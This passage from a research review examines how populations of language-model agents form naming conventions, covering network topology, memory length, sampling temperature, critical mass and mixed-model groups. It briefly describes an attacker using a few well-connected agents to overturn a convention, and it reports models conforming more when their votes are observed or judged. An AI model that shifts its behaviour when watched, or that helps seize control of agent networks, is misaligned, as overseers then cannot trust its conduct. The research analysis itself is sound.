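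Agreement on the other word is sometimes stable too, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because populations above the threshold never reach it. The same word would still be a convention by the attractor standard, which concerns how firmly the pattern holds, while the other standard concerns how it arose.

The entropy of the outcome measures arbitrariness by degree, which avoids a sudden change of category. Among populations of GPT-4o agents that agreed on either "White" or "African", the share choosing "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent over four increasing group sizes. The entropy fell from 0.95 bits to 0.86, 0.14 and zero.

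Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters told the agents what to care about. When agents earn points for matching, theory predicts that conventions will form. These experiments don't show which norms agents would form around things that matter to them without an explicit score, such as approval. Anagnou and Salge describe experiments by Bito and colleagues that come closer to testing this. Models voted on questions with no correct answer after reading peers' arguments for the other option. Five of the six models conformed more when others could see or judge their vote, for example in a performance review. That resembles a response to normative expectations, although the peers were only text in a prompt and couldn't reward or punish the models.

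### Fixed neighbours and longer memories

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members. For three of the four models, agreement took longer when agents had fewer neighbours, up to twelve times as long with four neighbours each as in a fully mixed population. Llama was the exception, and for three of its word pairs agreement was faster when agents had fewer neighbours. Llama populations also had the strongest preferences between words, so this may be Ellison's effect, in which a convention with a clear advantage spreads faster through local contact.

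The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". Fully mixed populations of 5,000 or more always chose "she", but populations of 100,000 in which each agent had four neighbours always chose "he".

Keeping the same neighbours throughout also affected whether agents agreed. Fully mixed Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", whereas populations in which each agent had four fixed neighbours always did. Reshuffling everyone's neighbours before each interaction made agreement disappear again.

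Longer memory tended to keep groups divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash each had three neighbours and remembered two, five or ten interactions. Longer memories left more letters in use, both in networks of tight clusters and in networks with short paths between agents. The clustered networks ended with more letters in use than the others, as Morris's account of cohesive groups would suggest.

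| Network and memory | Interactions until the group settled | Final matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, 2 remembered | 419 | 99.6% |
| Short paths, 10 remembered | 615 | 85.2% |
| Clustered, 2 remembered | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered, 10 remembered | 190 | 89.1% |

A longer memory made agents in clusters commit to a letter sooner, because they kept hearing the same one from the same few neighbours. It slowed agents that received conflicting signals, because a longer record preserved the conflict. In the clustered groups that settled fastest, different parts of the network settled on different letters.

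### Critical mass in machines and people

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention in networks where a few agents had many more links than the rest. The median number needed, across all models and words, depended heavily on where the committed agents were in the network.

| Position of committed agents | Critical mass | Their share of all link ends |
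|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 3% | about 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Least-connected | 35% | about 17% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the network's reported distribution of links. It suggests that the committed agents' share of interactions matters more than their number. The network with more evenly spread links fits this pattern. Its critical mass was 13 per cent of the population when the committed agents were chosen at random and 15 per cent when they were the least-connected agents, but that 15 per cent had only about 13 per cent of the link ends. An attacker who controls a few well-connected agents could therefore change a convention that looks secure in a test where any agent can interact with any other.

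The models behind these medians differed widely. In fully mixed populations of 10,000, the median critical mass for overturning the stronger word ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-4o to 44 per cent for Qwen's QwQ. For Llama's weaker words, the median was 0.2 per cent. In the earlier experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 per cent.

People in the comparable experiment switched to the minority's convention when the minority reached 21 to 25 per cent. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven of the twelve small models, and none of the estimates fell in that range. Two models switched at 20 per cent, and five switched only at 30 per cent or more. Two others kept their convention against every minority tested, up to 40 per cent, and two never formed a convention. The remaining model was not tested against a minority.

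The mismatch is less conclusive than it appears. In a population of 24, each agent is about 4 per cent of the total, and six agents is the only minority size within the human range. The two models that switched at 20 per cent were only one or two agents short of it. There is also little reason to expect these agents to match the human figure. Under the simple majority rule described for the laboratory experiment, the critical mass depends on how many encounters each agent remembers. These agents remembered five, which gives a critical mass of 17 per cent. The five models that switched only at 30 per cent or more therefore needed a larger minority than the rule predicts.

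The models' sensitivity to wording is a stronger reason not to use them as stand-ins for people. Presenting an agent's description of itself as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention from 90 per cent to zero. Giving Llama 3.1 agents a self-interested personality raised that model's share from zero to 100 per cent.

AI agents seem to resemble people even less when norms depend on punishment. In a game where four agents contributed to a common fund, eight of eleven models matched people's average contributions in the first round, but none did in the final round. The option to punish others raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models.

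Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The numerical results may not hold for newer models, but the dependence on group size and contacts probably will, because it follows from how the game works.

### Precision in language models

The formula for sampling a language model's next word has the same form as the logit rule. The model's "temperature" T replaces 1/λ, so a higher temperature makes its output more random. But the formula uses the model's scores for possible words, not payoffs, so an agent at a low temperature can be very consistent and still choose actions with low payoffs.

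The M and Q data allow a rough estimate of the agents' precision, λ, in terms of payoffs. Suppose an agent expects its next partner to do what the last one did, and matching is worth 1 more than not matching, as in the corridor game. Repeating after a success 99.4 per cent of the time then corresponds to a λ of 5.1, and switching after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time to a λ of 3.6. Both are well above 2, the minimum for a convention in that game. Under the logit rule the two values of λ should be equal, because a wrong choice loses the same amount in both cases. The gap suggests that agents also give some weight to their own past choices or rewards.

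Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared these influences directly. At every memory length, a model in which agents make logit responses to their partners' recent choices fitted better than one in which agents repeat choices that have earned high payoffs. The better-fitting model is close to Young's, in which agents respond to a sample of past play.

The order of the records in an agent's sample can also affect which word it chooses. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, showed models two records of one word and one of another. When the minority word came last, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 favoured it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the 32-billion version. In each of 72 matched settings, populations of both versions reached agreement at some point, but the smaller version's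 populations later broke that agreement in all 72 settings and the larger version's in only three.

More randomness can even speed up agreement. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used a version of the naming game in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker offers a word from its list, and a language model decides for the listener whether to accept it. If the listener accepts, both agents discard all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't already there.

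Let π be the chance of accepting a word already on the list and φ the chance of accepting one that isn't. When two words remain, let a and b be the shares of agents with only the first or only the second, and c the share with both. Under these rules the first word's lead, a − b, changes at the rate

(c/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)(a − b)

so a lead grows only if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1, which is the condition that De Nobili and colleagues derive. Accepting unfamiliar words works against the leader because it has more followers to lose. The three models they tested behaved quite differently as the temperature rose from 0.05 to 2.

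| Model | π | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Falls from about 1 to 0.55 | Up to about 0.5 early on |
| Mistral (7 billion) | About 1 throughout | At most about 0.15 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | Falls from about 0.75 to 0.3 | Close to zero |

Llama's populations took longer to agree at higher temperatures. With π at 0.55, a lead can grow only after φ falls below about 0.33, which fits the long delays. Mistral's populations agreed quickly at every temperature. Phi-3's agreed much sooner at higher temperatures, where its agents kept short lists of words. At the lowest temperature, they collected more than 30 words each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, Phi-3's π was slightly below the required one third, so a group of 150 can apparently agree by chance even where the theory for very large populations predicts that it won't.

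### What the naming game can't measure

These naming experiments cannot reveal agents' attitudes to risk, because every name offers the same two payoffs. A cautious agent and a bold one should both choose the name their partner is most likely to use. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need something like the A/B game and, as with people, a separate measure of what the agents expect. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether a population of language models would tend towards the maximin convention or the risk-dominant one.

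Waldner and colleagues' assumption that AI agents maximise expected payoff is also unsafe. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that responders received 40 points for rejecting an offer, which made rejecting any lower offer the payoff-maximising choice. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40 points, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points.

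### Populations of different models

Each population described so far consisted of copies of a single model, which is the case most favourable to agreement. Saab and Abdallah also mixed models, in groups of ten agents that chose between invented words for 200 rounds. A group of Qwen2.5 agents reached lasting agreement. When two of its members ran TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the group still did so under most ways of pairing agents. When those two ran Yi instead, the group reached temporary agreement at best, although groups made up entirely of Yi agents nearly always finished in agreement.

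Another mixture repeatedly ended with eight agents saying "sol" and the two Yi agents saying "vel". This split persisted despite frequent contact between the models. In about a thousand meetings where a Yi agent saw another model use a different word, it adopted that word in at most 3 per cent of cases. If matching is worth 1, an agent with one partner on "vel" and eight on "sol" would need a private preference for "vel" worth at least 0.78 for "vel" to be its best response. Yi had no strong initial preference for the word, but it responded less to what others did. When three records all showed the same word, Yi followed it in only 15 or 22 of 30 tests, depending on the word, while the Qwen models followed it every time. The two Yi agents therefore acted much like a committed minority that was too small to convert the rest.

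Pairing rules can also divide a population. When Saab and Abdallah paired agents with those whose preferences were most similar, none of 27 mixed groups reached agreement, even though every agent had a partner in every round.
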